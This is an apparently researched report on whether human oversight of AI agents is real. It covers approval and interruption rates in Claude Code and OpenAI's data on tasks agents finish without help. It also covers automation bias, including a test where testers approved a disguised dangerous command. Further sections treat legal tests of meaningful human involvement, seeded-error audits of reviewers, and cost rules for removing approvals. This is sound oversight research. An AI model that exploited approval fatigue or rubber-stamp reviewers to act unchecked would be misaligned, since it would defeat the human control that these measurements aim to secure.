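In a sample of nearly a million tool calls on the API, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because, in manual checks, Claude sometimes found a person involved where there was none, but was nearly always right when it found no one. However, a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it, so the 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the data.

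The 73% also can't be converted into a no-touch rate of 27%, because a job that takes an agent hundreds of calls counts hundreds of times. If people supervise nine jobs of ten calls each and leave one job of 910 calls alone, they take part in 90% of the jobs but only 9% of the calls.

Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore be stepping in least on the work that is hardest to check afterwards.

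### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

By 750 sessions, Claude Code users choose full auto-approval about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupt more. These trends are compatible because a user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. With approvals off, the user has to interrupt instead.

This switch could account for the whole increase in interruptions. Suppose users, however experienced, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they don't. If sessions are equally long, doubling the share of auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% raises interruptions from 5% to 9% of all turns, which matches Anthropic's figures. The 1% and 21% are invented, but the example shows that experienced users may not be watching more closely than beginners who have also turned approvals off. Comparing new and experienced users within auto-approved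 sessions would show whether they are.

The experienced users may also be unusual. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Users who distrusted the agent may have quit well before then. That would raise the auto-approval rate among those who remained, even if nobody's habits changed. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

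Product design affects both figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who tire of the default approval prompts can isolate the agent's tools in a "sandbox" or turn the prompts off. If a vendor changed that default, auto-approval could rise sharply even if users trusted the agent no more than before.

### Could agents handle more latitude?

Anthropic concludes from its February data that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If the model's ability alone determined their length, each release should have produced a jump, so it is reasonable to think other factors matter. But the smooth growth could also come from users adopting each new model gradually, or from steady product improvements, and neither would imply that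 the models could handle more autonomy than they were given.

Records from Anthropic's own staff are more persuasive. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Still, staff may have given it more freedom only as fast as it improved, in which case there was no overhang.

Anthropic also compares its longest turns, of about 42 minutes, with an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, using a measure from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. METR's is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time the agent ran, so an agent that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would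 already be working at the limit METR measured. METR's figure also assumes a 50% success rate, in tests where mistakes have no real consequences. That rate would be too low for an agent to pay invoices unsupervised.

Anthropic's evidence is compatible with an overhang but doesn't establish one. A direct test would randomly assign people to supervise the same tasks more or less closely, then compare the results and how serious the errors were. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, used a similar design to compare two models. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Because everyone had the same task, a change in what people chose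 to delegate can't explain the difference. METR did not vary the supervision, but a company could do so with its own invoices.

Newer models may well have widened any gap since February. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. That makes it harder to say how much independence a given model could handle.

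### Tasks that agents finish without help

OpenAI tracks how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers delegate, and how often a person has to intervene. It published *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and a second report, "The jagged frontier", on 18 November. In October, agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The hours are estimates of how long a person would take, so an agent may have finished a "four-hour" task in minutes.

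This indicator is stricter than the no-touch rate, because a task counts only if the agent also succeeds. The other 54% of tasks therefore include successes with human help as well as failures. OpenAI estimated that agents succeed without intervention on 25% of tasks that involve writing code for running finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, overlooks the successes with human help and says that agents fail 75% of such tasks.

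OpenAI's September report gives a different, worse-sounding figure for the previous six months. More than half of the *successful* tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention. Both kinds of figure can be true. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, 80 succeed, and 35 of those need no help. The unassisted completion rate is 35%, and 56% of the successes involved an intervention. OpenAI also updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures don't form a single trend.

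An AI agent serves as a classifier, judging whether each task succeeded. For the September report, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If vaguely defined tasks are harder to judge and more likely to need help, this omission makes the agents' success rate look higher than it is.

The biggest difficulty is that researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be entirely due to better agents. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models. If a team delegated only these two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the total, the unassisted rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

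The unassisted rate can also hide progress, because it may not rise at all if people respond to a better agent by giving it harder work. OpenAI's September report describes researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks over the year, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a wider shift from single exchanges to long delegated tasks. Grouping tasks by estimated human hours removes some of the effect of harder assignments, but researchers can still pick the easier tasks within each group.

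If a company's log records each case's type, the company can correct for a change in the mix of cases. It calculates the new no-touch rate for each type, then averages those rates using the old proportions. Suppose 98% of simple invoices and 60% of complex ones go through untouched both last year and this year, while simple invoices grow from half of the total to 80%. The overall no-touch rate rises from 79% to 90%. With last year's proportions it stays at 79%, which is correct because the agent handles the same share of each type without help as before.

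Total running time is harder still to interpret, because an agent that repeats a failed experiment adds as much of it as one that makes progress. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. That is about 46 hours, which is possible only because several agents run at once. In mid-August the figure was 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI had not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much scientific output.

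### Who makes the decisions

A count of interventions treats an instruction that sets a project's direction the same as one that only corrects a file name. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) looks at the decisions themselves, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. *Planning* decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. *Execution* decisions concern how to do it, such as which files to change or which commands to run.

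On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to about ten actions by the agent. The number was about eight in sessions where users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made most of the planning decisions.

People who seemed to know their subject delegated more per prompt. Novices' prompts typically led to five actions and experts' to 12. Success backed by evidence such as passing tests was also more common among more skilled users, occurring in 15% of novice sessions and 28% to 33% of those rated intermediate or higher. A long run without human intervention can therefore result from a precise instruction rather than neglect. However, Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

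The study leaves out non-interactive use, such as agents in automated pipelines, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People probably step in least in these sessions, so the 70% and 20% figures likely overstate the human share of decisions across all uses of Claude Code.

The same count would be misleading for the invoice workflow. Finance staff might write 20 payment rules in a year, while the agent makes 120,000 decisions under them. People would account for almost none of the decisions counted, even though a single rule, such as the £4,950 limit, governs thousands of payments. The company's log should therefore record every rule change and who made it, as well as the actions people take on individual invoices.

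## Checking whether human approval is real

An approval looks the same in the log whether the clerk studied the invoice or never read it. If the clerk approves without judging, the workflow is effectively automated, and classifying it as human-approved puts it at the wrong stage. A workflow is also misclassified if it is called automated when people do part of the work without it being logged.

### How often reviewers stop a bad action

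Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following bad advice and missing problems that the machine did not flag. For example, a clerk might hold a valid invoice because the agent wrongly called it a duplicate, or overlook a changed bank account because no warning appeared.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people stop a dangerous action. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it (13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%). Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed.

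About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it came early in the session, but only about 5% refused it after 50 or more earlier requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been approving quickly from the start.

The testers had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk, so people may review real work more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was comparing the testers with auto mode, an automated check that replaces most of these approvals. It made auto mode the default for many subscribers in August. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

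Using both checks would have helped little more than auto mode alone. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so together the two checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. It also leaves out actions that users have allowed in advance. At some point, 62% of users have switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, likely because they have opinions about the plan, whereas a permission request interrupts them with a technical detail. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds,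 so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes.

In medical experiments, bad advice also misled reviewers, though less drastically. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) randomly varied the AI advice that 457 clinicians received on written cases of hospital patients. Systematically biased advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy from 73% to about 62%, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial with a language model and 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI. Half received sound advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three. The second group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower.

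*AI Consilium* cites trials in which doctors with AI outperformed doctors without it but did not automatically outperform the AI working alone. A company therefore can't assume that having a person review a good agent's work will reduce errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome. So the company has to measure the invoice clerk's catch rate itself rather than rely on the testers' 13.6% or the doctors' scores. The interface is the easiest of these factors to change. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Showing the clerk the delivery record next to the invoice will probably help more than a paragraph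 explaining why the agent recommends payment.

### What the law counts as human involvement

For some decisions, it also matters legally whether a person really judged the case. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains that these are decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right would cover the invoice company's hiring decisions, but mostly not its payments to other companies.

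The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice and usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The agency calculates the probability that a person will repay, and a bank then decides whether to lend. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision would risk leaving a gap in legal protection, and that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

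The Court set no percentage in SCHUFA, but its reasoning suggests looking separately at what happens after an unfavourable recommendation. Suppose an agent screens 1,000 job applicants and recommends rejecting 800. Managers reverse four of those recommendations, then discuss the other 200 applicants at length and change the outcome for 60. They follow the agent in 93.6% of all cases, which may look like real scrutiny, but they follow it in 99.5% of the cases where it recommended rejection. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it does not settle how much work a reviewer must do when the recommendation comes from within the same company.

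The dispute over a recent Dutch fine against Uber is partly about whether people took part in decisions about drivers at all. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed and, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*, says it never automated permanent deactivations. A record of who reviewed each driver's case and what that person looked at could settle such a dispute.

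The EU has considered changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure.

The UK has already replaced Article 22 in its law. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now make most kinds of significant decision this way, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the people affected, let them respond to and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

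The Act sets a much lower standard for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. It counts a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. A veto that nobody ever uses would therefore be enough to take a decision outside that definition.

The general UK test requires more, at least as the regulator reads it. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the UK's data protection authority (the ICO) expects the reviewer to have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's limits, and take the relevant data into account. The reviewer has to do this for every decision before the organisation applies it to the person. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. So if an agent at the exception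 stage makes significant decisions about people, every case that no person reviews is solely automated, even if a supervisor closely watches the overall flow.

This guidance may still change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO was also collecting evidence about AI agents for a statutory code, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

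The regulator has found that employers often mistake automated decisions for human ones. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers it studied thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, because a manager selected the candidates. In one case study, the software rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Successful applicants can still receive a human decision in the same workflow.

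These findings give reason to doubt surveys in which organisations report whether they check their AI. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a UK government study in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. The organisation whose manager glanced at the red applications could truthfully have said that it checked outputs too.

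EPIC, a US privacy group, warned in its comments on the draft guidance that the rules could leave a "massive loophole" if a human only has to press a button while the system makes the meaningful decisions. The ICO's treatment of the red applicants closes that loophole in principle, but enforcement is harder because somebody has to show that the click involved no judgement. The draft guidance tells organisations to record how the human took part, but a record with only the reviewer's name and the word "approved" proves very little about whether they used any judgement.

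According to the ICO, an employer that finds its managers rubber-stamping decisions must either arrange a real human review of every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the required safeguards.

### Testing the invoice clerk

The easiest test is to measure how long each review takes. A clerk who works 160 hours a month has about 58 seconds for each of the 10,000 invoices, while a proper check takes three minutes. If the median review time in the log is four seconds, the clerk reviewed at least half of the invoices too quickly to compare them with their orders and delivery records.

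A low median review time is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove neglect. The clerk might spend four seconds on each of 9,500 routine invoices, or about 11 hours, and 15 minutes on each of 500 unusual ones, or another 125 hours. This may be a sensible way to divide the month, but then nobody is really approving the 9,500, and the register should not list them at the approval stage. Long review times can also mislead, since the clerk may leave an invoice open while away from the desk.

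A little algebra shows why a high approval rate is ambiguous. Let *e* be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, and *c* the clerk's *catch rate*, the share of those errors that the clerk stops. If the clerk never refuses a correct proposal, the approval rate is

1 − *e·c*.

An approval rate of 99% means only that the agent's error rate (*e*) multiplied by the share of errors the clerk catches (*c*) is 1%. The agent could be wrong 1% of the time with a clerk who catches every error, or wrong 5% of the time with a clerk who catches one error in five.

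| In 10,000 invoices | Excellent agent, attentive clerk | Weaker agent, inattentive clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong proposals the clerk stops | 100 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong proposals the clerk approves | 0 | 400 |
| Expected catches among 50 seeded errors | 50 | 10 |

Seeded errors are known mistakes that the company places among the real cases. Because the company knows how many there are, it can measure the catch rate, *c*, directly. If the clerk stops 20 of 50, *c* is 40%. With only 50 errors, this estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 54%. The same rate with 200 seeded errors would narrow the interval to about 33% to 47%.

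The company can then estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose the clerk refused 100 real proposals in the month, and all 100 were wrong. At a catch rate of 40%, the agent made about 250 errors, and the clerk approved 150 of them. The ends of the interval give a range of roughly 90 to 260 approved errors. A finance director who has seen only the 99% approval rate would not expect even 90.

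The estimate depends on the seeded errors being about as hard to spot as real ones. An invoice for £4 million instead of £400 is too obvious to test much, while a bank account number with one altered digit may be harder to spot than any error in the normal queue. The company can copy mistakes from past audits, in roughly the same proportions. It should also spread them across the day and the queue, since Anthropic's testers did worst after many requests. And it needs a reliable way to block any seeded payments the clerk approves, so that it doesn't lose real money.

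The clerk should know that the company seeds errors, but not which invoices contain them. A secret test could damage trust if the clerk discovers it. Announcing the test may make the clerk more careful, which helps if the seeding continues. But a single announced week will probably overstate the usual catch rate.

A high catch rate can also come from refusing too many invoices. A clerk who refuses 40% of them at random would stop about 40% of the seeded errors without reading anything. The company should therefore report the catch rate together with the share of valid invoices that the clerk refuses.

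The company can also use seeded errors to find out *why* the clerk misses things. It could hide the agent's recommendation on a random half of 100 seeded invoices and ask the clerk to decide before seeing it. Suppose the clerk stops 35 of the 50 invoices with the recommendation hidden, but only 20 of the 50 where the agent's "pay" recommendation is visible. The difference of 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 49, measures how much the agent's advice sways the clerk. The company could then reasonably have the clerk decide first more often, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. If the clerk does equally badly in both halves, the cause is something other than deference to the agent, perhaps a lack of time, training or access to the delivery records.

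None of this helps if a refusal has no effect. The company should track what happens to each refused invoice and count how many it paid anyway without new evidence. If a manager routinely overrules the clerk to avoid annoying suppliers, the clerk has formal authority but little real authority, even with a catch rate of 100%.

A good catch rate doesn't satisfy the legal test by itself either, because it is an average and the ICO's draft guidance requires meaningful involvement in each decision about a person. A recruiter might catch 90% of seeded errors and still reject the lowest-scoring applicants unread. For decisions about people, the seeded cases should therefore include good applicants whom the software has wrongly rated red.

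### People the log leaves out

Hidden human work creates the opposite illusion, making a system look more automated than it is. In Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, customers pick up goods and leave, and the system uses cameras and sensors to work out the bill. The technology news site The Information reported in April 2024 that the system relied on about 1,000 people in India, and that about 70% of sales in 2022 needed human review. Amazon disputed this, saying that its staff mainly label shopping data to improve the system, and check only a small minority of visits where the software can't determine with confidence what someone bought.

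Checking a basket before the customer gets a bill lowers the no-touch rate, but labelling last month's footage to train the software doesn't, because it isn't part of any customer's purchase. If the 700 reviews per 1,000 sales were all basket checks, the no-touch rate would be at most 30%. Amazon's description implies a much higher rate, but its phrase "a small minority" is too vague to compare with the 700.

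In 2025, US federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had told them that the app used AI to complete online purchases without human help, except in unusual cases. The prosecutors alleged that its actual automation rate was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, including routine ones. At the exception stage, people would handle only the unusual cases.

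The invoice company could be misled in the same way if it buys its agent from a supplier. Its own log lists 9,460 of the 10,000 invoices as untouched. If the supplier's contractors corrected the agent's reading of 3,000 of those before returning the results, the true no-touch rate is 64.6% rather than 94.6%. The company is then partly buying outsourced clerical work. Its costs and capacity depend on those workers, and more people see its financial documents than it may realise.

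The contract should require the supplier to report every human action on a live case, including actions by subcontractors, and to count training work separately. The company can also check processing times for signs of human labour. If an invoice takes 20 seconds on a weekday morning but two hours on a Sunday night, people may be doing some of the work, although the supplier may instead be processing invoices in batches. Sending 2,000 test invoices unannounced at three in the morning would reveal more, because software can usually absorb the extra work or slow down predictably, while a small night shift would fall behind. A large night shift could still keep up, so the company also needs the right to inspect the supplier's access logs and staffing records.

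## Deciding which approvals are worth removing

Once a company knows how many errors its reviewers catch, it can work out which approvals save more money than they cost. The answer often differs between cases in the same workflow, so it is usually a mistake to make a single decision for all invoices, for example.

### The cost rule

As before, *e* is the agent's error rate and *c* the clerk's catch rate. Let *L* be the loss from an uncaught error and *r* the cost of a review. A review prevents the loss only if the proposal is wrong and the clerk notices, which has a probability of *e·c*. Review therefore pays for itself when

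*e·c·L* > *r*, or *L* > *r* / (*e·c*).

Suppose the invoice company's US branch pays another 10,000 invoices a month, and a clerk who costs $40 an hour spends three minutes checking each one. Each check costs $2. If the agent is wrong on 1% of invoices and the clerk catches 40% of its errors, one check in 250 prevents a bad payment. Those 250 checks cost $500, so approval is worth keeping only where an error would cost more than $500.

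Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same rule from the errors that remain after review, which here affect 0.6% of invoices. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives a simpler version, the standard cost-loss model, which assumes that review catches every fault. That would put the limit at $200. The clerk misses some faults, which makes each approval less valuable and raises the limit to $500. The company could also improve the reviews. Catching 80% of faults would lower the limit to $250 and justify requiring approval for many more invoices.

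If the company loses the full amount of a bad payment, the limit on the invoice's value is also $500. If it recovers half on average, that limit doubles to $1,000. Suppose it recovers nothing, and that 6,000 of the branch's invoices are under $500 and average $200, while the other 4,000 average $3,000.

| Invoices that need approval | Cost of reviews | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
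| All | $20,000 | $52,800 | $32,800 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Those over $500 | $8,000 | $48,000 | $40,000 |

A manager who considered only the first two options would keep every approval and spend $12,000 a month reviewing small invoices to prevent $4,800 of losses. The $500 limit determines which invoices the clerk should read, whereas the £4,950 limit in the company's register determines whether to pay an invoice that the clerk hasn't read.

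*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers, but not people, follow a rule of this kind. The prompt stated that each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours, so the full 27-minute check was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. Almost every reviewer checked everything or nothing, and the switch came near that rate. At an error rate of 5%, 54% checked every line. A company that uses an AI reviewer should therefore be careful with the figures it states, since understating the loss from an error could stop the checks altogether.

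### Delay, wrong refusals and repeated errors

Lonkar notes that the basic rule leaves out delay, mistakes introduced by the reviewer, and errors that occur together. Let *d* be the cost of delay per invoice, *f* the share of valid invoices that the clerk wrongly refuses, and *h* the cost of each wrong refusal. Review then pays when

*e·c·L* > *r* + *d* + (1 − *e*)·*f·h*.

If delay costs $1 per invoice and the clerk wrongly refuses 2% of valid invoices at a cost of $50 each, the right-hand side rises from $2 to about $4, and the limit rises to about $1,000.

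Delay can also cost more on larger invoices. Suppose every supplier gives a 2% discount for prompt payment, and waiting for approval loses the discount on one invoice in ten. The delay then costs an average of 0.2% of an invoice's value, half of what review saves. If waiting loses the discount on more than one invoice in five, approval costs more than it saves on invoices of any size, and the company should speed up its reviews before it considers a limit.

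The clerk's time may run out too. Checking all 4,000 invoices over $500 takes 200 hours a month, and the clerk has 160. An hour spent on $600 invoices then can't be spent on $3,000 ones, so a review costs more than $2. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this effect and find that reviewers with a long queue rationally check fewer of the AI's outputs. In one of their examples, as risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, the reviewer goes from checking drafts with at least an 11% chance of error to only those with at least a 33% chance. Busy periods such as the end of a quarter can therefore bring more errors and less checking at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person in advance.

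A review is worth more when the error it catches would otherwise recur. Suppose a supplier changes its invoice layout, and the agent then overpays by $100 on each of that supplier's 40 invoices a month. None of these invoices is worth reviewing on its own, but catching the first error lets the company prevent the other 39, which would cost $3,900. If the clerk catches 40% of such errors and each miss is independent, the chance of noticing the problem within the first five invoices is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. But an error that doesn't show on the clerk's screen will get through every time. If the error is visible, the company can require approval for only the first few invoices after a change of supplier, layout or AI model.

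Darapaneni and colleagues consider errors that spread from one unreviewed action to the next. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *H* the expected harm from one of them, and *s* the strength of the spread. The expected cost per action is

*r*(1 − *a*) + *H·a*(1 + *s·a*).

Without spread, the cheapest choice is to review everything if *H* exceeds *r*, and nothing otherwise. With spread, partial review can be cheapest even if *H* is below *r*, because each additional unreviewed action does more damage than the last. In the paper's examples, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78% when *H* is about a third of *r*, but only 8% when *H* is 80% of *r*. The formula treats all actions as identical and assumes that review prevents all harm, so it gives a rough share to review but doesn't identify which actions to review.

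### Reversibility and verifiability

*L* depends partly on whether the company can reverse an action. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that saves changes to a software project, which developers can undo, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. A payment falls between the two because a bank may recall it if somebody notices in time, so *L* also depends on how soon the company finds the error.

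The value limit would fail badly if the company applied it only to payments, because *L* should include every loss that an action makes possible. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but it can send every later payment to a fraudster. If $30,000 would go out before anyone noticed, then at the same error and catch rates, requiring approval for the change saves $120 on average. That is enough to justify a 15-minute call to the supplier, which costs $10.

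Verifiability, which *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) defines as how far a non-expert can assess the quality of an output, affects both *c* and *r*. A clerk can quickly compare an invoice for printer paper with the order and delivery record. A $3,000 consultancy invoice is harder to check because the clerk may be unable to tell whether the consultant did the work. If a 30-minute check costs $20 and catches only 5% of errors, it saves $1.50 on average, so it fails the cost rule.

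The rule only compares requiring this clerk's approval with requiring no approval. Both are poor options for consultants' invoices, so the rule doesn't show that the agent should pay them without approval. The company could instead send the invoice to the manager who hired the consultant, or have a person handle it from the start.

### How authority affects effort

The cost rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but people may try less hard when an AI does most of the work. Athey and colleagues study this by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model. An AI finds the employer's favourite option with probability *E*, at no effort. An employee learns what the options are worth with probability *p*, which rises with effort, and then prefers an option worth *αB* to the employer instead of *B*. Whoever lacks the final say reports what they have found. The employer's expected payoff is

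*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*p·α·B* if the AI decides, and

*p·α·B* + (1 − *p*)·*E·B* if the employee decides.

Employees have more reason to work when they have the final say. When they don't, their findings matter only if the AI has found nothing, which tempts them to "fall asleep at the wheel".

Suppose *E* is 0.8, *α* is 0.9, and the AI's choice is worth half as much to the employee as the employee's own favourite. With one simple formula for the cost of effort, *p* is 0.6 and the employer gets 0.86*B* if the employee decides. If the AI decides, *p* is only 0.2 and the employer gets 0.84*B*, even though the AI is better at finding the right option. A weak AI can do harm even as an adviser. If *E* is 0.3 and the employee decides, the employer gets 0.81*B*, compared with 0.90*B* without any AI, because the employee relies on the AI and makes less effort. If *E* is at least *α*, however, the AI should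 always decide.

This result depends on the employee caring which option is chosen, and on the employer having no way to motivate them except the right to decide. An invoice clerk probably doesn't care which invoices are approved, so having authority may do little to increase the clerk's effort. The employer could use pay instead, but Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon which finds that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

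A better agent can weaken the case for approval in two ways: it makes fewer errors, and the clerk may catch a smaller share of them. If the agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and the clerk's catch rate falls from 40% to 20%, the limit rises from $500 to $2,000.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested how an AI's confidence affects people's effort. About 1,500 people judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the estimate was 50%, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly. A bigger problem was that people trusted their own information too much and overrode confident AI estimates that were usually right. When the estimate was 50%, though, people were right 62% of the time.

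The best policy let the AI decide when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, and sent the rest to people. In a second experiment, this policy was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when people made every decision with the AI's help. The AI alone would have been right about 73% of the time. These experiments used GPT-4o in 2024. For a leading model of mid-2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that sending some cases to people would still be best, but only barely better than full automation. Their measure counts every mistake equally, so a company might still want a person to review its largest payments.

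### Checking only the end of a chain

A workflow can also lose several human checks at once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have the AI do it and check the result, repeating until the AI succeeds. If one check takes time *t* and the AI succeeds with probability *q*, the expected checking time is *t/q*. When the AI does several adjacent steps, it forms a *chain*, and the person checks only the last one. The expected time is then

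*t* / (*q*₁·*q*₂·…·*q*ₙ),

where *t* is the time to check the final step. In one of their examples, the three steps are as follows.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check the AI once | AI's chance of success | Cheapest on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

Choosing the fastest method for each step separately takes 35.4 units of time, while chaining all three steps takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. So the AI does the second step even though it usually fails at it, because stopping for a person there would break the chain and bring back the slow first step.

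The saving relies on strong assumptions: failures are independent, the AI's attempts are free, and checking the final result takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. It also assumes that the person spots every failure and that the only consequence of a failure is another attempt. These last two assumptions matter most for payments. The example chain succeeds on about 26% of attempts. If the person caught only 40% of the failures, about 63% of the results they accepted would be wrong. The work would also look faster, because the person would send fewer attempts back.

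Chaining can make delegation move in jumps. As AI improves, the cost of any fixed arrangement of the work falls smoothly, but at certain levels of quality a different arrangement becomes cheapest. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with two steps, one easy for AI and one hard, and a quality scale that runs up to 1. Below 0.5, people do both steps by hand. From 0.5 to about 0.92, the AI does only the easy step. Above 0.92, it does both and a person checks the final result. A small improvement from 0.91 to 0.93 therefore moves the whole hard step to the AI, though a larger one from 0.6 to 0.9 moves no work at all. In the invoice workflow, one redesign could replace separate checks of the agent's reading, matching and payment with a single check of the payment. The share of automatic steps would then rise suddenly, but that would not prove that the agent had suddenly improved.

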